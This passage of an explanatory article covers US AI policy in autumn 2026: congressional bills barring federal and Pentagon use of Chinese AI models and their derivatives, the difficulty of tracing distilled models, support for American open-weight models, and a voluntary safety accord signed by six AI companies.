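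Members of Congress preferred to start with the government's own purchases. On 1 October, Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced a House bill that would stop federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would impose a similar rule on the Pentagon and name ten developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Neither bill had become law when Zhou wrote.

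The defence bill would also cover derivative models, which developers make by fine-tuning, compressing or merging a restricted model, or by training on its outputs. An American start-up that fine-tuned Kimi K3 to check aircraft maintenance records could still sell the product to an airline, but not to the air force. If it had distilled Kimi K3 into a new model, a buyer might find no obvious trace of the original in the weights and would have to rely on the start-up's word. A version of this problem arose in 2023, when Biden's order defined a dangerous model by what others could turn it into.

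American open models got encouragement but few firm commitments. In August, the White House listed 15 technologies critical to national security, including cryptocurrency but not open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). Reflection AI, which has Nvidia as a major investor, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October.

The main new commitments of the autumn concerned companies rather than models. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and Nvidia both publish weights. An auditor at Meta could ask how the company decides that a model is safe to publish, and whether it also tests versions with the safeguards removed.
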